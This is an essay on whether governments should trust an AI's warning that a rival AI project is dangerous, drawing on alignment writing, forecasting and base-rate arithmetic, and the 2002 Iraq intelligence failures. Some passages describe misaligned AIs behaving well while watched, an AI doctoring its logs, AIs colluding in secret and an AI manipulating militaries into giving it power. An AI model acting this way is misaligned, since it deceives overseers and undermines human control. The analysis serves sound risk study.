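# Would leaders act on an AI system's warning that a rival AI project is dangerous?

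## The warning and the decision it asks for

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and many researchers worry that a developer could lose control of such a system, with catastrophic results. A developer can't eliminate this risk just by being careful, because someone else may build the dangerous system. As AI systems get better at analysis, an AI might be the first to notice the danger.

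Suppose a company has spent months testing its most capable AI system and believes it is safe. The system has been reading chip orders, published papers and reports from the government's intelligence services. It tells the chief executive, and a day later the head of government, that a named project in another country will lose control of its AI within about five months, that the outcome will probably be catastrophic, and that only stopping the project will prevent it. The chief executive has no authority over the foreign project, but the head of government could try to stop it through diplomacy, hacking or air strikes. No leader is publicly known to have received such a warning, so predictions about how one would respond have to rely on arguments, forecasters' scenarios and past warnings about other dangers.

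### Why one safe system does not settle the matter

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned AI pursues something else, though it may behave well when people are watching. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. A system that faithfully carries out one government's orders is aligned in this sense even if every other government fears those orders, so a foreign government would not be much reassured to hear that the AI behind an accusation is "aligned".

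Aligning one AI system also does not align the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he argued that even a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building a lethal system "3 months or 2 years later". In the sequence he imagined, DeepMind develops artificial general intelligence first and holds back. Another company follows within a year and perhaps holds back too. The technology then reaches less cautious companies, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another. Hardly any of them want a disaster, but they go ahead because they expect something profitable or exciting and do not believe that it will destroy the world.

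A participant in that discussion asked why an aligned AI could not help stop the others. Yudkowsky answered that an AI powerful enough to do that would be too hard to align in the time available. The case above rests on the large assumption that someone has aligned such an AI anyway.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond the ablest humans; a red ace is a good outcome and a black ace a terrible one. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and drawing one doesn't affect the aces still in the deck. A pivotal act is a card that changes the game itself, for example by raising the share of red aces from 10 per cent to 90. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 per cent to 51 would be welcome but wouldn't count. Arbital's candidates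 include using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising. In arguments about rivals, the term usually means, more narrowly, a single action by the holders of the first powerful AI that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one.

By this standard, the strike the head of government is considering is not a pivotal act, because it would stop only one foreign project. If the reasoning behind the warning is sound, other dangerous projects will follow, and a leader who approves a strike on one should expect a second warning about another. That creates pressure for something much bigger, such as permanent control over everyone's AI research, which many people who take the danger seriously are unwilling to support. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that it is itself unsafe for a single actor to try to bring about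 such an outcome, and that nobody should advocate such an attempt.

### Whether the people in charge would dare

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) discusses what the owners of a first aligned system would do. Herd, an alignment researcher, assumes that the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems roughly as capable as people in all areas) will follow their owners' orders. He also assumes that progress is gradual enough that no owner suddenly acquires an overwhelming weapon. To stop rivals, an owner would then have to break into their networks, sabotage their projects, and monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

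Herd wrote that the humans in charge may not have the "chutzpah" to try. They might find it once their AI has carefully explained what happens if AGI spreads, "or they might not". He thought a government was more likely than a company to act, but also more likely to start a nuclear war by doing so. In later edits he moved towards expecting action, because the danger now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups to control such systems would probably attempt a pivotal act even at high risk. He hoped they would declare a global moratorium, share the benefits of their AI widely, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. All of this depends on leaders coming to their senses once they are talking to a superhuman AI, and Herd asked his readers to help work out how likely that was.

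Several commenters thought a pivotal act unlikely, or beside the point. One observed that such an act is illegal, that the leading AI companies mostly obey the law, and that in 2024 there was no sign of any of them planning one. The commenter thought governments were better candidates because they routinely block adversaries, but a government would be unsure whether the act was necessary and how far the rival had got. As a precedent, the commenter cited the Soviet atomic bomb, which the United States did not prevent even though doing so might have kept its monopoly. The precedent is useful because American leaders knew the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, so disbelief cannot have been the main thing holding them back.

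Another reader objected that the world would be paying attention by then, since years of visible AI progress would have changed what the public and politicians were willing to consider. Herd replied that his argument only requires people to make poor decisions, which they do constantly. A further comment was that people have often ignored calls to accept a loss now to avoid a catastrophe later, and the catastrophe has not come. Herd granted that there have been false alarms. But he added that some disasters were averted because somebody listened, and that here only one or a few well-informed actors would need to listen.

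The most hopeful reply points out that every major player will have superhuman advice. Suppose it is obvious to any superintelligent adviser that a winner-take-all contest probably ends in disaster, and that some cooperative arrangement would leave the typical participant better off. Then all the leaders will hear this from their own AIs, at least until they order them to stop saying it. The commenter noted that this does not prove either premise. Herd doubted the second, and nobody in the thread proposed an arrangement he found workable.

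The argument has another weak point when applied to the opening case. It works only if all the advisers are honest, and the warning is that one of them is not, or soon won't be. The rival's leaders may be getting reassurance from the system the warning is about. Still, the argument shows that a good adviser might recommend something quite different from an attack, starting with a phone call to the other capital.

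Some proposals describe what the two capitals could then discuss. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in capping the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research, with heavy verification because the parties do not trust each other. A plan reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) would have the same two countries carry out a "verified slowdown", stretching the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Neither scheme requires anyone to accept an AI's accusation against a particular project, which is an advantage, but it does not look as if governments could negotiate either one from scratch in five months. Herd, in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, thought that governments that grasp the security importance of AGI early enough might work with China to slow the spread of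 AGI, and that they were less likely to try this alone.

Herd also argued that ethical people tend to be more timid about risking mass destruction, so the worst actor is the most likely to move first. Readiness to act on a warning is therefore no sign of good judgement. He expected the early systems to be only slightly superhuman and highly uncertain. Such an AI could not determine whether a risky pivotal act was the right move, and even a much smarter one would have to guess at its rivals' plans and capabilities. If he is right, an honest system would give odds rather than the unqualified forecast of the opening case, and people would have to decide how much weight to give them.

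### What people have done with clear warnings

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are gloomier about how people would respond. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning might get a minimal, unserious or disastrously counterproductive response.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as their example of the minimal response. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts already worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Then millions of people died in a pandemic whose origin researchers still dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that a laboratory was responsible should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, which few people do and which in their view has yielded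 almost nothing. As of August 2025, that work continued largely unfettered around the world, and the subject had become more partisan. They allow that a shock can also set off a harsh response, even against something that did not cause it. They cite the aftermath of September 11, when the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq in a war that also rested on an alarm about weapons that officials had not checked well enough. Some US officials had wanted to topple that government before the attacks, which gave them the excuse. They suggest that politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to push through a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were prepared.

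These warnings were events, whereas the opening case has only a forecast. On balance, that probably makes leaders less likely to act, since a forecast comes without damage or deaths. But a forecast can name a project, a date and a remedy, while even the cause of the pandemic remained in doubt. Some shocks have also taught people what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how NASA recovered from the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI developers cannot trace a failure in this way and simply retrain the system until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

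The Iraq example suggests that leaders tend to use a shock to do what they already wanted. A head of government who regards the rival state as an enemy might accept the AI's warning too easily, and one whose economy depends on trade with that state might keep finding reasons to doubt it.

### Four questions

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes close to the opening case. The American president orders the AIs of two competing companies to examine each other. One of them, Elara-3, grows confident, correctly, that the other, Agent-4, is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has doctored its own logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's record. After a week and hundreds of tests, the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging it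 "more likely than not" misaligned. Chinese experts, whose own AI is secretly conspiring with Agent-4, lean towards thinking Agent-4 is better aligned than Elara-3. They suspect that the US government condemned Agent-4 for refusing to serve American dominance.

That president had legal power over the company and did not need to order a bombing. The same odds seem a much weaker reason to attack a project in another country.

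*AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, includes warnings that leaders should not have trusted. A misaligned AI convinces the American military that China is using its AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both sides believe their AIs and give them more power. In the alternative ending, a committee overseeing the leading American company has evidence that the company's own AI may be deceiving it, and votes only 6–4 to slow down and reassess. These stories are invented, so they are not evidence of how often such things would happen. They help show that the head of government faces four separate questions, and that answering one does not answer the others.

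- Would leaders believe the warning? This depends on their view of the rival and of the AI, and on habits such as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence.
- Could they check it? They would need to check the claims about the foreign project and also the system making them. Yudkowsky warned that an untrustworthy superintelligence could argue people into almost anything, so one needs grounds for trusting it before weighing its arguments.
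- Would they act if they believed it? The Soviet bomb suggests that belief can leave a government exactly where it was.
- Would acting be right if the warning were false? Leaders have to choose before they know. An attack on a harmless project could kill people and start a war for nothing, and it would make the next warning harder to believe, whereas a request for inspections that turned out to be needless would cost far less.

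### Why the danger is harder to show than a missile

All four questions would be easier if the warning were about a missile. An aerial photograph can show a missile on its launcher, engineers can estimate its range from its size, and a sceptical minister can look at the picture. In the opening case, the catastrophe has not begun, and the system that would cause it may not be finished. There is also unlikely to be a smaller version of the harm to use as evidence because, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. If the leaders stop the project, nobody will be able to prove that it would have caused a catastrophe.

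The system is dangerous because of what it would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, and that behaviour is encoded somewhere in an enormous set of numbers. The data centre looks the same from above whether or not the AI inside is aligned. In 2021 Yudkowsky complained that researchers could display interesting patterns inside a network but could not tell whether it was plotting to kill them. Developers are often unsure what their own systems would do. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, an article on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, notes that developers cannot reliably predict every capability that will emerge in training, and that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in use. The foreign developer may therefore deny the accusation in good faith.

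The rival also holds the numbers, and the leaders who receive the warning cannot run their own tests on its system. The rival has commercial and military reasons to keep them out, whether or not it has anything to hide.

Waiting may improve the evidence, but it also uses up the five months. The dilemma in the title of One Giant Leap's article is whether to act on incomplete evidence or wait for evidence that may come too late. A commenter on Yudkowsky's discussion expected countries to intervene against a state whose AI was racing ahead, with nuclear threats if necessary, because they would fear becoming powerless even if they cared nothing about alignment. The commenter allowed that the rival might instead progress so gradually that no moment would seem quite right for a confrontation.

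## What the warning would have to show

The AI in the opening case delivered a single forecast. For that forecast to justify an attack, five separate claims have to be true:

1. The rival project has, or will soon have, an AI capable enough to be dangerous.
2. The project's methods will leave that AI unsafe.
3. The failure will be catastrophic.
4. It will happen within about five months.
5. The proposed measure, stopping the project, will prevent it.

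These claims are of different kinds. What the project has already built is a fact that somebody knows and a spy might find out. Whether a training method tends to produce an unsafe AI is a question about a mechanism, which scientists anywhere can investigate. The date, the scale of the damage and the effect of an air strike are forecasts, which a single stolen document can rarely settle. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, in a textbook excerpted in Ariel Sheen's *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), similarly separate secrets, which intelligence services can uncover, from mysteries about where events are heading and what key people intend.

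### Who could have the evidence

A rival's engineers know best what their AI can do, but outsiders can learn a lot from public evidence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, according to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026). Papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress, but officials had not talked often enough to the people who followed this evidence. China-watchers had also assumed that a country short of the best chips could not build a leading model, but Chinese engineers wrote software that got more out of the chips they had. An AI that infers capability from chip orders could underestimate a rival for the same reason.

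Officials may also be unable to judge what they find. An article from Stanford University (2026) quotes a complaint that the most powerful tools now come from outside government, which has little capacity to test them. The head of government might have to ask the company that owns the AI that gave the warning, and that company would profit if its rival disappeared. Officials would find it even harder to establish what the project will soon have. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected one.

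Evidence about the project's methods could come from its papers, its former employees, its earlier models, or experiments that repeat its training on a smaller scale. Good test results from the rival would not refute the warning, since a misaligned AI may behave well while people are watching. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected weaker systems to misbehave in ways people notice, and such incidents to become rarer as systems got better at predicting what people would catch. A clean recent record could therefore mean either that the AI is safe or that it has become better at avoiding detection.

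Nobody has direct evidence that the failure would be catastrophic, and people might notice it and shut the system down. Carlsmith estimated that even if misaligned AIs had already done more than $1 trillion of damage, the chance that they would go on to disempower humanity permanently would be 40 per cent. The word "catastrophic" also needs a definition. Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines the term to include any event that causes more than $100 billion of damage. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, would qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* instead asked about events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The difference matters because a leader might consider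 an air strike to prevent deaths on that scale but would be unlikely to consider one to prevent damage like Katrina's.

The date in the warning would be a forecast, based partly on the rival's training schedule, which its managers know and a spy could steal. But the schedule shows only when they expect to finish the AI, and a misaligned AI might behave well long after release, until seizing power was worth the risk. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen historical cases, lists among the barriers to early warning the difficulty of predicting when a "system shock" will happen, meaning an abrupt failure of a complex system that no single actor planned.

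Forecasters disagree by years even about milestones that are easy to measure. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 2037 among the public. The claim of "about five months" is very exact compared with that nine-year spread.

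Whether an attack would prevent the catastrophe depends partly on things the leaders' own side knows, such as what its bombs can reach, and on things the rival knows, such as whether it keeps copies of the AI elsewhere. It also depends on how the rival's leaders would respond, which is a mystery in Heuer and Pherson's sense, possibly even to those leaders. SCSP and CETaS (2025), an American and a British security research group, named scarce data and the modelling of individuals' decisions as challenges for AI in strategic warning. AI has improved a great deal since then, but it still has no publicly known case of one state attacking another's AI project to prevent a loss of control to learn from.

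### Multiplying the claims

Suppose the AI gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. A minister who heard the five separate estimates would probably guess that it was much higher.

The running totals give a 51 per cent chance that the project would cause a catastrophe sooner or later, a 41 per cent chance that it would do so within five months, and a 33 per cent chance that it would do so within that time and that the proposed attack would prevent it. A leader deciding whether to open talks can start from the first figure, but one deciding whether to strike needs the last. Whether 33 per cent is enough depends on how much harm the strike would do.

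This arithmetic works only because each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of paths to catastrophe, uses the same multiplication rule and points out that the events need not be independent. If the AI had judged each claim on its own, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if all the doubts arose in the same circumstances, and zero if they never overlapped, because five doubts of 20 per cent add up to 100 per cent. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experts for conditional forecasts of the kind needed here. The experts estimated how likely AI progress was to speed up sharply if AI matched top human researchers by 2027, and then how likely extreme effects on society were if that speed-up happened.

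A long argument needs near-certainty at every step to give high confidence in its conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied the reverse situation, in which a developer argues that its own AI is safe. They examined a seven-part fragment of such an argument and found that each part needed about 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95 per cent, which they thought extremely difficult to achieve. The five claims in the warning would each need about 99 per cent to reach 95 per cent overall, and about 87 per cent to reach even odds. Barrett and colleagues also found that a more thorough argument tends to score lower because it has more steps, so an AI that spells out its doubts could look less convincing than one that skips over them.

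Carlsmith's estimate shows how sensitive these products are to their inputs. He multiplied six conditional probabilities and got about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Low and high inputs gave results from 1 to 40 per cent, and about a year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He lists several ways the method can mislead. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier claims are true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. They are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra claim lowers the total. And the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, the rival's AI might cause its catastrophe in the seventh month, or by a route not covered in the warning. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) allows for more than one route by adding two separate chains.

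Carlsmith also warns that stating an argument in fewer steps can hide how many things have to be true. A sensible check is to ask the AI directly how likely the catastrophe is and compare its answer with the product of its probabilities for each step. A large gap means at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

### What a single flag means

A leader can also set the AI's reasons aside and ask how often such a warning would be right. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2 per cent of comparable projects are dangerous, and that the AI flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Among 1,000 projects, it would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged projects, or about 27 per cent, would be dangerous, so most warnings would be wrong even though the AI catches most dangerous projects.

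The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of comparable projects that are dangerous:

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

A better AI helps less than one might expect. If 2 per cent of projects are dangerous, catching every one of them raises the chance that a flagged project is dangerous from 27 per cent to only 29. Halving the false alarms instead raises it to 42 per cent.

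The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the same pattern in a real security problem. In its example, 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies, and all 10,000 take a lie-detector test that is more accurate than the Council expected any test to be in practice. Between 95 and 99.5 per cent of those who fail are innocent, depending on where the examiners set the pass mark. If 10,000 criminal suspects take the same test and half of them are guilty, 83 to 98 per cent of those who fail are guilty.

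It therefore matters why the AI looked at this project. If the intelligence services had good reason to worry about the project before they asked the AI to assess it, the project is like a criminal suspect, and a high base rate may be fair. If the AI scanned every project it could find and picked this one, the low base rate for employees is the better model. Leaders also need to avoid counting evidence twice, for example by treating chip orders that first made the services suspicious as the AI's discovery.

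The flag calculation covers only whether the project is dangerous, so the comparable figure from the chain is 51 per cent. An AI is overconfident if it usually gives its flags a 51 per cent probability but only 27 per cent of them are right.

### Why people dispute the base rate

The National Research Council suggests counting spies by starting with the 139 known from 1940 to 1994 and adding an estimate of those the public never heard about. There have been no AI catastrophes of this kind to count. A sceptic can take that as a sign that the base rate is tiny, while someone more worried will answer that earlier projects are not comparable because they had not built anything capable of such a catastrophe. More counting will not settle this, because the two disagree about which projects to count. Nor can anyone measure the 90 and 5 per cent directly, because there is no collection of projects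 known to be catastrophically dangerous on which to test the AI.

Expert surveys offer substitutes, but their estimates differ widely. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median answer was 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent, as reported in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from the second study's looser definition of catastrophe. But forecasters also disagree about how the world would react, and some in the Institute's survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed so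 many people.

Neither figure is a rate per project. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 projects share the risk equally. The 1 per cent then becomes 0.05 per cent for each project, and a project flagged by the AI described above has a less than 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. The 21.5 per cent becomes about 1.1 per cent for each project, and a project flagged on the same evidence has about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous.

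### Warning of something that has never happened

Intelligence analysts often have to warn without a base rate. The CIA training aid recommends looking for precedents that match the present case in some important respects, and borrowing analogies from medicine or engineering. It also recommends a range of scenarios over a single prediction, and a premortem, in which analysts assume their assessment is wrong and work out why. It lists pressure for "clean story lines" and the fear of crying wolf among the things that stop analysts from warning well.

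Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that a report of a real breakthrough can be hard to tell from an error at first. Cold fusion would have transformed energy production, but the claim did not hold up. The discovery of prions in 1982 contradicted the prevailing view that anything infectious must contain DNA or RNA, but it turned out to be correct and eventually changed food and blood safety. An AI's warning that sounds absurd could also turn out to be right or wrong. Time and independent testing settled the earlier cases, but the head of government has only five months.

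They also suggest giving decision-makers a permanent devil's advocate, and asking scientists to work under the rival's constraints to see what they would build. Such exercises fail when participants don't know the rival well and make the choices they themselves would make. In the opening case, one team could make the strongest argument that the foreign project is safe. This could show which assumption the warning depends on most, though it wouldn't produce a base rate.

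A former intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that warnings usually concern vulnerabilities and possibilities, while forecasts concern likelihoods, and that warning is easier than forecasting. A possibility could be enough to justify a request for inspections. The AI in the opening case is asking for much more, so it should give the leaders likelihoods.

### A warning that leaders could use

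A usable warning separates the claims, gives each a probability, and names an observation that would refute it or at least badly weaken it. With the illustrative figures, it might look like this:

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is, or soon will be, dangerously capable | 80% | Inspectors find that it fails at tasks the warning says it can do |
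| The methods leave it unsafe | 80% | Outside researchers repeat the methods and do not find the predicted fault |
| The failure will be catastrophic | 80% | The developers show that they can contain the AI and shut it down |
| It will come within five months | 80% | The project postpones the training run by a year |
| Stopping the project prevents it | 80% | A second site holds a copy of the AI |

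Choosing the observations takes care. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. They turned the responses into 75 questions that future events could answer. One is whether developers will have to spend more than $5 million disabling an AI after it has, for example, hacked into key systems or copied itself. The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a forecaster's estimate, allowing for how likely each answer was. The near-term questions they tested were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting websites, though only eight forecasters did the rating. By this standard, it is of little use to name an observation that would refute the warning but will almost certainly never happen,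 such as the rival publishing everything about its AI. Leaders could also ask another AI system which observations the first one left out.

The AI should commit to a list of findings that would count for or against its warning before anyone inspects the rival project. Otherwise it could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt and an invitation as a trick, and nothing the inspectors reported would change its conclusion.

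## Iraq in 2002: an alarm accepted without enough checking

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found that almost none of this was true. Much as in the opening case, the American government had to decide whether to attack another country because of a secret report about what it was building.

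The report was a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and thought it had probably stockpiled 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They had "moderate confidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The team found no biological stockpiles.

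The most detailed public account of these errors is the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President George W. Bush appointed the commission, which was led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. It had full access to the agencies' documents on Iraq's weapons. Long after the estimate's claims had begun to prove wrong, one of its main drafters told the commissioners that it still deserved an "A".

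### Suspicions left over from the 1990s

The agencies had good reason to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had repeatedly deceived UN inspectors. American analysts had also underestimated its weapons programmes. In 1990 they expected no Iraqi nuclear bomb until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer. They had thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, and Iraq later admitted to more than 30,000. When Saddam Hussein's obstruction ended the inspections in 1998, analysts assumed he would take advantage of the inspectors' absence.

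The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to hypothesise that Iraq had banned weapons, but complained that analysts gradually stopped treating this as a hypothesis and began to demand proof that Iraq had none. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that the nuclear programme was dormant. Several human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers took this for disinformation. One source explained that Iraq would never admit to having none, because in the Middle East that would amount to suicide. The Survey Group later reached a similar conclusion, finding that Saddam had destroyed his stocks in the hope of escaping sanctions but still wanted to look strong. The weapons specialists who wrote the estimate never seriously considered that he might be bluffing.

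### The aluminium tubes

Before 2001, analysts had seen no firm evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In March 2001, they learned that it was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs.

The Department of Energy, which employs most of the government's nuclear experts, disagreed. Its analysts thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run. The tubes exactly matched the dimensions and alloy of those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department.

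The CIA drew confidence from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. But the Center's rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, or how precisely machined the tubes had to be for it or for the Italian rocket Iraq had copied. In 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian rocket's specifications. This check would have been easy and directly relevant, but the agency turned it down in early September because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

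Analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges interpreted other evidence to fit that view too. The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version. When CIA contractors spun the tubes in January 2003, the first results suggested that they were too weak for centrifuges. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractors issued a correction that supported the CIA's view but did not convince the Energy Department. Analysts at the CIA and the Army's centre called Iraq's own explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, a cover story. By then almost nothing could have counted against the centrifuge theory. Analysts would have found it harder to explain away the evidence if they had written down beforehand what would count against the theory, as the AI in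 the opening case should.

The estimate included the dissenters' objections, but its wording hid how deep the disagreement went. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing its attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together and a report that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA counted the attempts to buy equipment as supporting evidence, but the tubes were its main evidence and it would not have reached that conclusion without them. The estimate nevertheless grouped both under "most agencies". An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the overall nuclear judgement, seeing at most a limited effort.

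### Curveball

The judgement on biological weapons depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad, codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was producing germ weapons in mobile laboratories. That service passed his account to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign intelligence service would not let American officers question him, saying that he would refuse to talk to them and spoke no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000, to look for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The tests were inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a terrible hangover.

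Nobody on the American side took responsibility for checking whether Curveball was telling the truth. Defense officials described themselves to the WMD Commission as a "conduit" and thought that judging him was the analysts' job. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this a serious lapse in its 2004 report. The analysts found his account detailed, technically accurate and consistent with what they already believed, and American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. These checks tested whether his story was possible, but they could not show whether anyone had built the design or whether he had seen any of what he described.

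In April 2002 a second foreign service warned the CIA that, although it was inclined to believe much of Curveball's account, some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally judge to be fabricators. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly took, but analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. The estimate called Curveball "credible" in the sense that his story was technically plausible, though most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy. It also attributed the claim to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three, who had each provided one supporting report. One retracted his report after the war. American officials had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate, but had not withdrawn his report.

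In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up, but that the service would deny this if asked officially. At a CIA meeting in December, one of the division chief's officers argued fiercely against relying on Curveball, and a weapons analyst argued just as fiercely for it. The analyst appears to have won. The official who had called the meeting regarded her as the authority on the case.

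The division chief says that he warned the CIA's deputy director about Curveball in person and mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN. Tenet and his deputy told the WMD Commission that they did not remember being told. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when it was put in writing and as it was passed up through the agency. Powell had spent days trying to remove every doubtful claim from his speech, but nobody told him that the claim about mobile laboratories was in doubt, and he presented it to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

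Investigators later found that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He also claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but he was outside Iraq at the time. CIA officers did not question him until March 2004, when he could not explain the wall. They suspected that he had lied to get asylum.

### How the certainty grew

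Curveball's story about germ weapons also made analysts more confident that Iraq had chemical ones. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's story changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The estimate presented the two findings separately, each with high confidence, and a reader would not have known that the same lie had raised confidence in both.

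The rest of the chemical case came mostly from satellite photographs of tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used the same type of truck to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying such weapons again. From the number of shipments, they inferred that Iraq had added to its stockpile in the past year, and from that they inferred that it had restarted production. They did not carry the doubts about each step into the next. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had also more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. The analysts did not know how much it had grown, and some of the increase in activity they saw may have come only from having more photographs. An AI told to watch one rival more closely could make the same mistake, since it would find more suspicious activity even if the rival had changed nothing.

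The estimate contained caveats. On page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the analysts admitted that they knew even less about it than they had before the Gulf War. Senators had asked for the document within three weeks, although such estimates normally take months. The analysts told the WMD Commission that the rush probably did not change their overall judgements. But phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the summary while officials were reconciling the text with a public paper written at the same time.

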